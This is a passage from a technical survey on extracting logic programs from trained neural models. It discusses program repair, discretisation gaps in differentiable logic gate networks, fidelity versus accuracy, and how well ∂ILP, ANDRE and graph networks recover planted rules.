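Deleting the clause scores better by this measure than correctly repairing it with step2, because the repair needs six more literals and avoids only five mistakes. Writing both steps into one clause gives the correct program the best score. A system such as ∂ILP, which allows only two conditions in a clause body, would have to use the version with step2.

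Researchers call the general problem theory revision or theory patching. *Tractability of Theory Patching* (1998) defines it for a program in which only certain clauses and conditions may change, given labelled examples. The problem is difficult partly because changing a clause affects every case that depends on it. In the example, switching off the second clause for odd numbers alone requires adding a condition that already distinguishes odd from even.

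Finding the faulty clause is also harder in large programs. For answer set programming (ASP), *Interactive Debugging of ASP Programs* (2014) narrows the search with test cases that the program should or shouldn't satisfy. *Debugging Non-Ground ASP Programs* (2018) notes that the possible reasons for a fault may cover the entire program, and describes an automated way to narrow them down to the faulty rules.

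Repair methods differ in how they measure the smallest change. *Normative design using inductive learning* (2011) counts the editing operations needed to turn one program into the other, following work from 1993. *A New Approach for Revising Logic Programs* (2016) adds or removes the smallest possible sets of whole rules. If whole rules are counted, deleting the second `even` clause is a smaller change than replacing it, so a repair method has to check the failing and passing cases before it compares sizes. *Stepwise Debugging of Answer-Set Programs* (2017) describes a repair method that uses ILP to find the corrected program and a measure of difference to keep it close to the original.

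### Repair with solvers and language models

Recent systems automate much of this loop. *Computation Tree Logic Guided Program Repair* (2025) represents an ordinary computer program as Datalog facts and uses Datalog rules to analyse its behaviour. It treats some facts as unknown, and a solver searches for values that produce the required analysis result. Those values suggest the patch. An earlier tool for this purpose relied on the assumption that adding facts never removes a conclusion. That assumption fails when rules contain "not", so the new system uses an answer set solver for that part.

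Other systems use logic to find the fault and a language model to write the correction. *Specification-Guided Repair of Arithmetic Errors in Dafny Programs using LLMs* (2025) tests this on verified programs in which the researchers inserted errors. The logical analysis listed the faulty line among its suspects for 89.7 per cent of the programs, and the best language model repaired over 70 per cent. The first figure overstates how well the analysis locates errors, because the suspects sometimes include a whole block of code or, in very short programs, every line.

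Language models also make mistakes when they write logic programs. *Neurosymbolic Repo-level Code Localization* (2026) describes a system that first runs each Datalog program through a parser. The system uses fixed rules to correct simple problems, such as a variable with a reserved name, and returns harder errors to the language model. *LLMs as ASP Programmers* (2026) has the model build a program from modules and display intermediate results, so that it can check the parts as well as the final answer.

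A program can be syntactically valid and still have the wrong meaning. In *Instantiation-based Formalization of Logical Reasoning Tasks using Language Models and Logical Solvers* (2025), the language model therefore writes concrete test cases along with the program. A solver checks the program against them, and if the program gives no answer, the model receives a failing case and tries again. The system marks an answer as verified only if all the test cases pass. This catches slips in the program, but if the model misinterprets the question, the test cases may contain the same error.

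These systems repair programs that people or language models wrote, and each program has one standard to meet, such as a set of tests or a formal specification. A program extracted from a trained model has two possible standards, the correct labels and the model's outputs.

### Right for the task, wrong about the model

The main objection to repair is that the repaired program may solve the task but no longer describe the model. Suppose a network trained to recognize even numbers classifies 0 to 10 correctly except that it also accepts 7. Repair against the labels gives the correct program for even numbers, which agrees with the network on ten of the eleven cases. The program differs from the network only on 7, so reading it won't reveal the network's one mistake.

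Repairing the program against the network's answers avoids this but makes it less tidy. Adding even(7) as a fact isn't enough, because the two-step clause would then derive even(9), which the network rejects. The program needs a separate relation for the exception. Oracle-based methods such as RuleMatrix use the network's answers as labels from the start, which is one reason their rule lists grow long.

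A recent study of medical data shows how easily the two standards get mixed up. In *From MLPs to Logic*, Alsowail, Ho and Mackie (2026) train a network, fit a decision tree to its predictions, turn the tree into rules, and remove rules that contribute little. One of their methods deletes one, two or three rules at a time and measures accuracy after each deletion, which took 469 tests for 14 rules about breast cancer. Deleting one rule reduced accuracy from 0.89 to 0.36, while deleting three others together raised it to 0.92.

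Deleting rules one at a time can underestimate the value of overlapping rules. If two rules identify the same ten cases, removing either one changes nothing, but removing both loses all ten. Alsowail and colleagues therefore also use Shapley values, a game-theory method for dividing credit. A rule's Shapley value is the change it makes when added to the program, averaged over every order in which the rules could be added. Each of the two overlapping rules gets a value of 5, because it adds ten cases if it comes before the other and none if it comes after.

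| Dataset | Network accuracy | All extracted rules | Rules chosen by Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.94 | 0.89 (14 rules) | 0.92 (4 rules) |
| Diabetes | 0.77 | 0.72 (31 rules) | 0.73 (8 rules) |

The shorter lists are slightly more accurate than the full ones and much easier to read. But Alsowail and colleagues present them as approximations of the network, and accuracy doesn't show how closely the two match. They define fidelity but give no figure for it in their results. On the diabetes data, the rules are wrong in 27 per cent of cases and the network in 23 per cent. The two disagree in 4 per cent of cases if the rules' mistakes include all of the network's, and in 50 per cent if they never make a mistake on the same case. Fidelity, the share of cases on which they agree, could therefore be anywhere from 50 to 96 per cent. For breast cancer, the same calculation gives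 86 to 98 per cent.

The objection matters less if the program will replace the network. A hospital that uses the eight diabetes rules to make predictions can test those rules directly, so the network's predictions are irrelevant. The objection matters a great deal if the hospital keeps using the network and shows doctors the rules as an explanation of the network's predictions.

### Loading the edited program back

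Another answer to the objection is to change the model to match the repaired program. Baugh and colleagues can do this with their DNF-MT policies, because the rules translate exactly into weights of −6, 0 and 6, and back.

Baugh and colleagues tested it on the corridor with doors. In the original task, the agent opens three doors with a "toggle" action and finishes by moving onto the goal. They made one version in which the agent must stop in front of the goal and toggle it, and another in which it must stand on the goal and toggle. An ordinary network trained on the original task failed at both. They edited the extracted rules by hand for each version. Each edited program has four rules, one for turning right, one for moving forward and two for toggling. Converted back into networks, the programs finished both tasks in the fewest possible steps without retraining.

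After this conversion, the rules describe exactly how the network chooses actions, because its weights come from the rules. But the experiment is small, and a person had to know which rules to change. The conditions in the rules are concepts the encoder learned, such as a_3, and the two-way translation doesn't cover the encoder. An edit can therefore change what the agent does when a_3 is true, but it can't change when the encoder sets a_3 to true.

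## Does conversion to discrete rules preserve what the model does?

Baugh and colleagues can translate exactly between rules and weights of −6, 0 and 6, but training rarely ends with every weight at one of these values. The four views disagree about how much the model's behavior changes when someone replaces the trained weights with discrete ones. Supporters of rounding expect little change, while researchers who require proofs expect a great deal, at least in some models.

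### Two inputs that always agree

A model with only two weights is enough to make rounding fail completely. Suppose a hospital records "fever" in two columns that always agree, and the correct output is 1 for a patient with a fever and 0 for anyone else. The model multiplies each column by a weight and adds the results. With an L2 penalty, training minimises

(w₁ + w₂ − 1)² + λ(w₁² + w₂²)

The minimum is at w₁ = w₂ = 1/(2 + λ). At λ = 0.2, both weights are about 0.45, so the output for a patient with a fever is 0.91, which is nearly right. A cut-off of 0.5 deletes both columns, so the output becomes 0 for every patient. Either column alone, with a weight of 1, would have given the right output for every patient.

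No other cut-off works, because any cut-off treats the two equal weights alike. Setting both to 1 gives an output of 2, which is as far from the right answer as 0 is. A weaker penalty doesn't help either, because the weights approach 0.5 as λ shrinks but stay below it.

The L2 penalty causes the even split, because the squares of two weights of 0.45 add up to 0.41, while the square of a single weight of 0.91 is 0.83. The L1 penalty is the same for every split with the same total, so the starting weights determine the outcome. Rounding one weight at a time, as Perreault and colleagues do, would avoid the failure here too.

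### Networks made of logic gates

Differentiable logic gate networks are the best models for measuring how much conversion to discrete rules changes a model's behavior. Petersen and colleagues introduced them in 2022 to make image classifiers that take little compute to run. The soft and discrete versions of a network have the same wiring, so researchers can run both on the same images and compare the results.

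Each gate takes two inputs from the layer before it. Two on-off inputs have four combinations, and a gate can output 0 or 1 for each, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible gates, including AND, OR and the constants 0 and 1. During training, every gate is a weighted average of all 16:

output = ∑ p(g) × g(a, b)

Here p(g) is the softmax probability of option g, and each option has a continuous version, such as a × b for AND. The last layer has one group of gates for each class, and the network predicts the class whose group has the highest total. Conversion keeps only the most probable option in each gate.

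Suppose a gate has probability 0.6 on AND and 0.4 on OR. If both inputs are on or both are off, AND and OR give the same output, so conversion changes nothing. If just one input is on, the soft gate outputs 0.4 and the converted gate, which is now AND, outputs 0. The next layer receives a different input, and these differences can build up over many layers.

These networks are not readable programs. One network trained in *Mind the Gap* (Yousefi, Plesner and colleagues, 2025) has 12 layers of about 256,000 gates each, or about three million in total. Such networks can provide evidence about whether conversion preserves behaviour, but not about whether anyone could understand the result.

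### Separating the sources of error

In *Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, Gerlach (2026) distinguishes three of the reasons a converted network can perform worse than it should. The table applies his definitions to an invented example in which the error is 12 per cent for the trained soft network, 8 for the best possible soft network, 10 for the best possible discrete network, and 15 for the converted network.

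| Gap | Definition | Example (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Training | trained soft network minus best soft network | 12 − 8 = 4 |
| Relaxation | best soft network minus best discrete network | 8 − 10 = −2 |
| Discretisation | converted network minus trained soft network | 15 − 12 = 3 |
| Sum of the three | converted network minus best discrete network | 15 − 10 = 5 |

The relaxation gap is never positive, because every discrete network is also a soft network that puts all its probability on one option per gate. The discretisation gap can be positive or negative, since rounding sometimes corrects mistakes. Gerlach calls the sum the discrete optimality gap. For large networks, researchers can measure only the discretisation gap, because nobody knows the best soft or discrete network.

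A poor program can still have a discretisation gap of 0. For example, if training gets stuck with full weight on the grandparent rule that covers only fathers, even though the labels also include mothers, all the error is in the training gap.

Gerlach credits Kim (2026) with splitting the discretisation gap into two parts. The selection gap comes from replacing each mixture of gates with its most probable gate. The computation gap comes from then running those gates on binary values instead of degrees of truth (any value from 0 to 1). For example, the continuous AND of two inputs of 0.6 is 0.36, but rounding both inputs to 1 first gives 1. The computation gap disappears if the network's inputs are already 0 or 1, because the continuous and ordinary gates then agree.

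### Why the most probable option can be the wrong one

Gerlach proves that picking the most probable option in each gate can give a bad network even if the soft network is perfect and every gate has nearly all its probability on one option. His proof uses gates that ignore their inputs. Suppose a network adds up the outputs of 100 gates, and the right total is 10. In every gate, the constant 1 has probability 0.1 and the constant 0 has probability 0.9. Each gate then outputs 0.1, so the total is 10. Conversion sets every gate to 0, and the total drops to 0, even though setting any ten gates to 1 and the rest to 0 would give a perfect discrete network.

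This is the same problem as in the fever example, on a larger scale, and it gets worse as the network grows. With 1,000 gates and a probability of 0.01, the soft total is still 10 and the converted total is still 0, but the entropy of each gate falls from 0.33 to 0.06. So low entropy in each gate doesn't guarantee that conversion preserves what the model does. Low entropy was better evidence for ∂ILP, which has only a few probability distributions, than it would be for a network with millions.

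The theorem shows that such solutions exist, but not that training usually finds them. In the example, the network with ten gates at 1 is an equally good soft solution and converts perfectly.

A better method would account for how each choice affects performance on the task. Gerlach describes an ideal version that fixes the gates one at a time. For each option in a gate, it calculates the average loss over all the discrete networks that could result, weighted by the probabilities of the gates not yet fixed. It then keeps the option with the lowest average. The final network's loss is never higher than the average loss of networks drawn at random from the trained probabilities. In the example with 100 gates and a squared loss, the method sets the first few gates to 0, sets one to 1 when the expected total has fallen too far below 10, and continues this way until exactly ten gates are at 1.

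The ideal method is impractical, because the number of possible networks grows exponentially with the number of gates. Gerlach therefore tested a cheap forecast for each option:

forecast change in loss = average of (slope of the loss × change in the gate's output)

Training already calculates the slopes, but choosing the option with the best forecast was unreliable and often increased the loss. This happened because a slope is accurate only for small changes, and the options with the best forecasts tended to involve large ones. In one network, the median squared change in a gate's output was 0.42 for these options and about 0.000003 for the most probable ones. The second figure supports the rounding view, since converting a typical gate barely changes its output.

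The forecast did prove useful for identifying gates where switching to the most probable option would increase the loss. Gerlach converted individual gates and compared the actual change in loss with the forecast and with the gate's entropy. Across the layers of two networks, the rank correlation was 0.58 to 0.99 for the forecast but only 0.02 to 0.45 for entropy.

He then used both predictors to decide when to fix each gate during training. The table gives the accuracy of the final discrete networks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes.

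| When the gates become discrete | Compact, small | Compact, medium | Tree-based, small |
|---|---|---|---|
| After training | 64.6% | 67.7% | 59.3% |
| All at once, partway through | 66.4% | 69.3% | 60.5% |
| One by one, once entropy settles | 64.1% | 68.5% | 60.0% |
| One by one, once the forecast is favourable | 66.3% | 69.3% | 60.8% |

Waiting until the end of training to make the gates discrete does 1 to 2 points worse than the best alternative, but the careful schedule does no better overall than fixing every gate at once. Gerlach concludes that adapting to discrete gates during training matters more than exactly when each gate becomes discrete.

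### Training on the discrete model

Yousefi and colleagues go further by using discrete gates from the start of training. At every training step, their method adds Gumbel noise to each gate's 16 scores and runs only the option with the highest result, so each option is selected with its softmax probability. A straight-through estimator then computes the gradients as if the gate had been a soft mixture of all 16 options.

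For the network with three million gates on CIFAR-10, training with Gumbel noise cut the discretisation gap by 98 per cent compared with a standard differentiable logic gate network of the same size. At the end of training, 49.8 per cent of the gates in the standard network still had their probabilities spread across the possible logic functions about as evenly as before training, compared with none in the network trained with Gumbel noise.

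The 98 per cent partly reflects training speed. Yousefi and colleagues limited training to 48 hours on a graphics processor, and the standard network was still improving when time ran out. Its gap might have shrunk further with more training. The new method reached the standard network's best discrete accuracy 4.5 times faster, which is an advantage, but it doesn't show how the two networks' gaps would compare if both were fully trained.

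When Yousefi and colleagues added the noise but kept the soft mixtures, the gap was larger than with discrete gates, though the network learned slightly faster. They argue that the noise also acts as a hidden penalty on sharp curvature in the loss, so that small changes to the weights do less damage. Their approximation of the average loss under noise is

loss + (π² / 12τ²) × total curvature

where τ is the temperature of the softmax. This suggests strong smoothing at low temperatures, but the approximation leaves out terms that grow like 1/τ³, so it is least reliable exactly there. Their measurements are better support, as estimated curvature did fall at lower temperatures. The same experiments confirm that a small gap is no guarantee of quality. The gap was small at every temperature, yet final accuracy was 57.5 per cent at τ = 1 and 48 per cent at τ = 2.

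Without the noise, discrete training removes the gap altogether. *On the Depth Scalability of Logic Gate Networks* (2026) gives the formula for each gate's output:

output = soft + stopgrad(hard − soft)

The two soft terms cancel, so the value is that of the discrete gate. "Stopgrad" makes the training software ignore the bracket when it calculates slopes, so the slope is that of the soft gate. The trained network is already the discrete circuit, so it needs no conversion. Any harm would instead appear in the training gap, because the slopes come from a different function than the output does.

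The loss from conversion varies widely between models. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez compared ways of training FLARE, their rule learner that adds up points. Their usual method runs the discrete model and takes gradients from a soft one. When they instead trained a soft version and read off the discrete rules only at the end, F1 on 42 datasets was about 8 points lower, a large loss. This compares two separately trained models, so it is not a discretisation gap. Results for other learners were mixed. NeuRules, which normally trains a soft model, did slightly better that way than with FLARE's method. The Rule-based Representation Learner (RRL) fell from 66.8 to 31.1 with a straight-through estimator and mostly predicted a single class.

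*Fully Trainable Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks and Lookup Table Networks* (2026) reports that removing the constants 0 and 1 from the gate options also reduces the gap significantly. Constant gates discard the information in their inputs, and more is lost with every layer. Gerlach's counterexample also depends on constant gates. However, the 2026 paper defines the gap as the soft network's best test accuracy during training minus the discrete network's best. These may come from different points in training, so the difference may not measure the effect of converting any single network.

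### What a program loses without its weights

Even if conversion gets every condition right, the printed program may leave out the weights that combine the rules. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez measured how much these weights matter. They generated up to 960 rules from 30 decision trees with random splits, then fitted only the weights, meaning the points each rule gives to each class. The average F1 was 72.2 over the 42 datasets, compared with 57.9 to 67.0 for the four published differentiable learners in the same experiment.

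The random trees can have far more rules than the learners, so the comparison is not matched for size. A fairer test used random rules of the same size, and a third version kept each learner's own rules but refitted their weights.

| Learner | As published | Own rules, new weights | Random rules of the same size, fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| RRL | 67.0 | 71.3 | 66.3 |
| RL-Net | 63.5 | 66.6 | 52.5 |
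| DR-Net | 57.9 | 59.5 | 51.2 |
| GradTree | 60.8 | 61.5 | 51.8 |

The learners' own rules beat random ones by 5 to 14 points when both have fitted weights, so the conditions do matter. But RRL as published is less than a point better than random rules with good weights. New weights also improved three of the four learners significantly, without changing a single condition. (The gain for DR-Net was not significant.)

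This is a problem for anyone who wants to print the rules as an ordinary logic program, in which a rule either derives its head or doesn't. Two further tests on FLARE give a rough idea of how much performance would be lost. When each rule could give points to only one class, as in a classical rule list, F1 fell by between 5 and 28 points on the datasets with more than two classes but did not fall on the two-class dataset. When only the five strongest rules counted in each decision, the average loss was 3.2 points. Neither test removes the weights completely, so a full conversion could lose more.

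Weights can matter even when a single rule determines the output. *Compact Rule-Based Classifier Learning via Gradient Descent* (Fumanal-Idocin, Fernandez-Peralta and Andreu-Perez, 2025) describes a model that can multiply the degree to which each rule holds by the rule's weight, then use the rule with the highest result. If one rule holds to degree 0.6 with weight 0.9 and another to degree 0.7 with weight 0.5, the model uses the first, by 0.54 to 0.35, although a reader who sees only the conditions would expect it to use the second.

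If each rule is either on or off, an exact program without weights always exists, but it may be very large. Suppose 20 rules give one point each and the model outputs "yes" at 10 or more points. Without helper relations, an ordinary program needs 184,756 clauses, one for each set of ten rules. The weighted version needs only the 20 rules and a threshold. For models that add up evidence, printing the weights is therefore usually more accurate and easier to read.

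### Measuring whether behaviour survives

Comparing accuracy before and after conversion shows whether the program can replace the model on similar data but, as with the diabetes rules, not how often the two agree. Yousefi and colleagues trained smaller standard networks on CIFAR-10 that classified every training image correctly both before and after conversion, so the two versions agreed on all of them. On test images, accuracy fell from 52.0 to 50.7 per cent after conversion, so the versions could have disagreed on anywhere from 1.3 to 97 per cent of them.

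Testing fidelity on new data shows whether the rules match the model only for the inputs tested, and an average fidelity score can hide failures like those of the converted DNF-MT taxi policies. A proof of soundness guarantees that, for any input, the model also predicts whatever the rules derive, but the rules may still miss many of the model's predictions. DRUM's sound rules could derive less than 7 per cent of what the model predicts.

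A decisive experiment would convert the same trained models by every method and check the results on all possible inputs. This would be possible with small logic gate networks. A tree of seven gates can combine eight on-off inputs, which have only 256 combinations. With fixed wiring, the tree has 16⁷, or about 268 million, discrete versions. A computer could try them all and find both the version with the lowest task error and the version that agrees most often with the soft network. Researchers could measure all of Gerlach's gaps at this size, although the best soft network would remain uncertain. They could then repeat the experiment with different penalties, random starts and larger trees.

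The views predict different results. If rounded networks agree with the soft ones on nearly every input at the penalty strengths that work best on new data, rounding is enough. If they agree only at strengths that reduce accuracy, the objective needs to change. If even the closest of the 268 million rounded versions often disagrees with the soft network, no method of rounding can preserve its behaviour, and a faithful program would have to use more gates or keep the weights.

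## Do the recovered rules match the rules that produced the data?

An extracted program can copy a model perfectly and still be wrong, because the model may have learned the wrong rules. This is hard to check with real data, since nobody knows the right rules. Researchers therefore use planted rules. They choose some clauses, generate facts or labels from them, train a model on this data, and check whether they recover the same clauses.

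Accuracy on real data is a poor substitute for comparing the recovered rules with the rules that produced the data. *ANDRE* lists rules learned from Countries, a dataset of which countries border each other and which regions they lie in. One sensible rule, that a place inside a region also lies inside any larger region around it, had an accuracy of 99.30 per cent on held-out data. Another rule, with an accuracy of 99.28 per cent, implies that if Germany is in Europe and France borders Germany, then Europe is in France. The dataset has only 1,110 facts about 252 places, so nearly all of the 63,504 possible pairs are negative, and a rule can score this well without deriving anything true.

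### When two programs count as the same

The strictest test is whether the recovered rules have the same text as the original rules. ANDRE fails this test on the grandparent task. It learned four clauses, one for each combination of mother and father, while the grandparent program from the family tree has three clauses and uses a "parent" relation that ANDRE did not learn. Both programs still derive the same grandparents from any set of father and mother facts.

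Logical equivalence is a better test, and a computer can check it for clauses without recursion. To see whether the three-clause program covers one of ANDRE's clauses, we turn the clause's body into a small dataset, such as father(p,q) and mother(q,r), and run the program on it. The program derives grandparent(p,r), so it covers the clause. In the other direction, replacing each "parent" condition with "father" or "mother" gives ANDRE's four clauses.

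No procedure can decide in every case whether two recursive programs are equivalent, so researchers usually compare their behaviour on inputs larger than those in the training data. The result depends on how large those inputs are. For example, the LSTM that counted correctly up to 72 would have passed any test that stopped at 70.

Two programs can also behave identically but have quite different parts. Evans and Grefenstette trained ∂ILP on pairs of images of digits, with a label for whether the left number was smaller. In one solution, the helper relation was "less than" itself. In another, the helper relation started just above the left number and counted up one number at a time, and the program checked whether the right number was among those reached. Both programs are correct, but a search for a clause that defines "less than" would find it only in the first.

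### How often ∂ILP finds the program

Evans and Grefenstette tested ∂ILP on 20 small tasks with error-free data, using 200 random starts for each. A run counted as a success if its mean squared error on new facts was below 0.0001. Every run succeeded on 11 tasks, and between 92 and 97 per cent succeeded on another four. The table includes the five hardest tasks and two others for comparison, along with versions of ∂ILP that use a different formula for "and".

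| Task | Product (standard) | Minimum | Łukasiewicz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even numbers, with "odd" as helper | 100% | 44% | 52% |
| Grandparent | 96.5% | 61% | 0% |
| Uncle | 70% | 60.5% | 0% |
| Next to a red node | 50.5% | 40% | 1% |
| Even numbers, with "two more than" as helper | 48.5% | 28% | 6% |
| Buzz (multiples of 5) | 14% | 35% | 3.5% |
| Fizz (multiples of 3) | 10% | 1.5% | 0% |

All three formulas match ordinary AND when the truth values are 0 or 1, so every version can express the same programs. They differ in the gradients they provide during training. The product passes a gradient to both conditions of a clause. The minimum passes one only to the condition with the lower truth value, and the Łukasiewicz formula passes none when the two truth values add up to less than 1. A low success rate may therefore reflect a poor search rather than a problem with the rules themselves.

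The two even-number tasks have the same answer but use different helper relations, and their success rates are 100 and 48.5 per cent. A success rate therefore depends on both the task and its template, which a person wrote. Evans and Grefenstette acknowledge the concern that a template can contain knowledge of the solution.

The results for Fizz and Buzz are weaker than they look. ∂ILP learned Buzz using two relations it had already invented for Fizz, "three more than" and "two more than". With success rates of 10 per cent for Fizz and 14 per cent for Buzz, a single attempt at both therefore succeeds only 1.4 per cent of the time. The paper's text gives 30 per cent for Buzz instead of 14. With 200 runs the standard error is about 2.5 points, so chance can't explain the difference. The two figures probably come from different settings.

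Metagol, an ILP system of the same period that uses symbolic search, solved 17 of the 20 tasks and got stuck in an infinite loop on the other three, while ∂ILP solved all 20 in at least some runs. Evans and Grefenstette warn against comparing the two systems directly because they need different kinds of template.

They also applied the pass mark to the weighted model, not to the printed clauses. On a small test this probably makes little difference. The test for Fizz covers only 7, 8 and 9, so in a run that passes, every truth value is within about 0.017 of the correct one. If a pair of clauses probable enough to be printed derived a false fact, that fact would have a truth value of about 0.1 or more, and the run would fail. On a large test, mistakes could get through, because one false fact with a truth value of 0.3 among 1,000 facts gives a mean squared error of only 0.00009.

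One way to avoid hand-written templates is to search for candidate clauses first. In *Differentiable Inductive Logic Programming for Structured Examples*, Shindo, Nishino and Yamamoto (2021) start from very general clauses and gradually make them more specific. At each step, they keep a fixed number of clauses that derive the most positive examples, and they later train weights for the collected clauses. The user no longer has to guess the shape of the program, but the search may discard a planted clause before training begins. In the family tree, the clause for a mother's mother derives only one of the seven grandparent pairs, while each of the other three combinations derives two, so the search would discard it first of the four.

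Shindo and colleagues also allow function symbols, which change the form of a correct answer. If s(X) stands for the number after X, the fact even(0) and the clause even(s(s(X))) ← even(X) define the even numbers without a helper relation.

### Can the training loss pick out the right run?

Evans and Grefenstette deal with the low success rates by keeping the run with the lowest training loss out of perhaps 100. If each run has a 10 per cent chance of success, the chance that all 100 fail is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000.

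The harder part is recognising it, and for Buzz the training loss isn't enough. The training labels cover the numbers 0 to 9, of which only 0 and 5 are positive, and this program gets all ten right:

```
buzz(X)   ← zero(X)
buzz(X)   ← zero(Y), five(Y,X)
five(X,Y) ← three(X,Z), two(Z,Y)
```

Here three(X,Z) means that Z is three more than X, and two(Z,Y) means that Y is two more than Z. The correct program has buzz(Y) instead of zero(Y) in the second clause, so it continues to 10, 15 and so on. The program above stops at 5. It doesn't refer to any particular number, and it fits the template that Evans and Grefenstette give for even numbers, so ∂ILP could learn it.

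Choosing the run with the lowest loss may select the wrong program. Suppose that in both runs the chosen clauses for "buzz" and "five" have probability 0.9 and the alternatives derive nothing. After one round of forward chaining, buzz(0) and five(0,5) both have truth 0.9. In the second round, the correct program gives buzz(5) a truth of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.73. The wrong program gives it 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81, because it uses zero(0), a fact with truth 1. The gap narrows in later rounds, but at equal weights the wrong program always has the lower training loss.

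Adding the number 10 to the training data would rule this program out. The Fizz data don't have this problem, because they include 6 as well as 3. Evans and Grefenstette attribute failed runs to local minima, which may be right for most of them. Counting the failed runs whose training loss was close to zero would show how many had instead found a general rule that fits the data but is wrong.

### What wrong labels do to ∂ILP

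In another experiment, Evans and Grefenstette flipped the labels on the same share of positive and negative examples before training on six of the easier tasks. The table gives the mean squared error on test data.

| Wrong labels | Predecessor | Less than | Member | Son | Connected | Undirected edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 10% | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.065 | 0.005 | 0.000 |
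| 15% | 0.007 | 0.006 | 0.002 | 0.171 | 0.030 | 0.005 |
| 20% | 0.117 | 0.005 | 0.013 | 0.171 | 0.079 | 0.007 |
| 30% | 0.425 | 0.071 | 0.034 | 0.400 | 0.250 | 0.032 |

Evans and Grefenstette write that ∂ILP still finds a perfect answer on five of the six tasks when 10 per cent of the labels are wrong, but their table shows zero error on only four, and on none at 15 per cent. They describe performance as reasonable with up to 20 per cent of wrong labels, which is true of some tasks but clearly not of "son".

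We can't tell from the errors when ∂ILP stops finding the right clauses. An error of 0.007 could come from truth values that are all off by about 0.08, in which case the printed program might still be perfect, or from a program that is wrong about seven facts in every thousand. To tell these cases apart, one would have to print the clauses from each run and compare them with the planted ones.

### Planted rules in ANDRE

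ANDRE's designers did make that comparison. Alongside an entropy penalty, their system has a similarity penalty that discourages rules from duplicating each other. Three more penalties are supposed to make the result a valid clause. They depend on how often each variable is expected to appear in a rule's body:

M(X) = ∑ (1 − probability of leaving the condition out), over all conditions that contain X

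- If X is in the head and M(X) is below 1, the penalty is (M(X) − 1)², so every head variable should appear in the body.
- If X is only in the body, there is a penalty that peaks at M(X) = 1, because a variable that appears once connects nothing. There is no such penalty at exactly 2.
- An optional penalty of ½(1 − cos 2πM(X)) is zero when M(X) is a whole number.

These three penalties can all be zero even when the model neither clearly includes nor clearly excludes any condition. For example, if it includes each of father(X,Z), mother(X,Z), father(Z,Y) and mother(Z,Y) with probability 0.5, then M(X) = 1, M(Y) = 1 and M(Z) = 2, the same values as in a finished grandparent clause. Only the entropy penalty discourages this even split. The split is nearly the same as the 0.51/0.49 split between father and mother that produced the father-only rule.

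ANDRE also computes "and" as an approximate minimum instead of a product. This helps when the inputs are uncertain. If two conditions each have a truth value of 0.7, their minimum is 0.7, but their product is 0.49, which falls below a cut-off of 0.5. When the designers switched back to products, average test accuracy fell from 92 to 76 per cent.

To test recovery, they gave each candidate condition a random truth value between 0 and 1 and labelled the cases with a planted program of one, two or three clauses. The three-clause program in the noisy tests was

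```
positive ← b9, not b1
positive ← b2, not b8
positive ← b5, not b3, not b7
```

Without noise, ANDRE recovered the program that generated the data in 11 of 14 settings. The three failures occurred on the smallest training set for each program (20, 50 and 200 examples). DFORL, an earlier differentiable rule learner, succeeded in two settings. With some labels flipped, ANDRE succeeded in 9 of 14 settings and DFORL in 1.

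| Planted program | Training examples | Wrong labels, ANDRE succeeded | Wrong labels, ANDRE failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One clause | 200 | 10%, 20%, 25% | 30% |
| Two clauses | 500 | 5%, 15%, 25% | 35%, 45% |
| Three clauses | 1,000 | 5%, 10%, 15% | 20%, 25% |

In some of these settings, the extracted program was more accurate than the model it came from. On noise-free data with three planted clauses and 1,000 examples, the soft model was right on 90 per cent of the test cases. ANDRE recovered the planted program, which is right on all of them because it produced the labels. The program and the model therefore disagree on about a tenth of the cases. This is expected on the rounding view, which treats the leftover weights as noise. As an explanation of the model, however, the program has a fidelity of 90 per cent.

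The tests favoured ANDRE in other ways. The planted programs combine items from a given list with "and", "or" and "not", as ANDRE's rules do. They contain no variables, so they don't test the penalties for valid clauses, which the designers switched off for the noise-free programs. *ANDRE* also reports only success or failure for each setting, after several restarts, so its results aren't comparable with ∂ILP's success rates.

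On ten standard relational tasks, ANDRE found a fully accurate program every time. In the same experiment, ∂ILP had an accuracy of 0 per cent on even numbers. Evans and Grefenstette reported that ∂ILP succeeded on that task in 48.5 or 100 per cent of runs, depending on the helper relation. Results for the same system and concept can evidently differ this much between test set-ups.

### Graph networks that follow the planted rules and more

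Graph neural networks don't output a program, so researchers check whether each rule that produced the data is sound for the trained network, meaning that the network always predicts what the rule derives. *Logical Expressivity and Explanations for Monotonic GNNs with Scoring Functions* (Morris, Tena Cucala and Cuenca Grau, 2025) does this for networks without negative weights. A scoring function uses the lists of numbers that the network has computed for two individuals to determine whether a given relation holds between them.

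The data came from LogInfer, a framework that adds the consequences of known rules to an existing knowledge graph. "Hierarchy" rules have the form S(X,Y) ← R(X,Y), and "symmetry" rules have the form R(Y,X) ← R(X,Y). A third dataset mixes ordinary three-condition rules with rules that contain "not". The table covers two of the four scoring functions. Its last column gives the share of all 605 possible one-condition rules that are sound, whether or not LogInfer applied them.

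| Planted rules | Scoring function | Planted rules that are sound | All one-condition rules that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy | RESCAL | 60% | 17% |
| Hierarchy | NAM | 48% | 23% |
| Symmetry | RESCAL | 92% | 7% |
| Symmetry | NAM | 40% | 15% |
| Mixed, some with "not" | RESCAL | 40% | 5% |
| Mixed, some with "not" | NAM | 45% | 59% |

The last column matters because a network that predicts everything would make every planted rule sound. One NAM model came close to this on a different dataset, NELL, where 970 of the 980 possible one-condition rules were sound and nearly half of the model's positive predictions were wrong. In the table, 92 per cent against 7 is good evidence that RESCAL learned the symmetry rules. NAM's 45 per cent on the mixed data is no evidence of learning, because an arbitrary one-condition rule was more likely to be sound than a planted one. (The planted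 rules there have three conditions, but in these networks extra conditions can only make soundness easier.)

With DistMult, another scoring function, 88 per cent of the symmetry rules were sound. Part of that result is built in, because DistMult gives a pair the same score in both orders. It would also treat "parent" as symmetric for the same reason. RESCAL's result is more convincing because RESCAL has no built-in symmetry.

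Even the sound rules don't describe these networks well. The results in the table come from networks that take the maximum over an individual's neighbours. Morris and colleagues prove that if a rule is sound for such a network, then so is a looser rule whose conditions on X share no variables with its conditions on Y. This is because the network computes its numbers for X and Y separately, so it can't check whether X's child and Y's parent are the same person.

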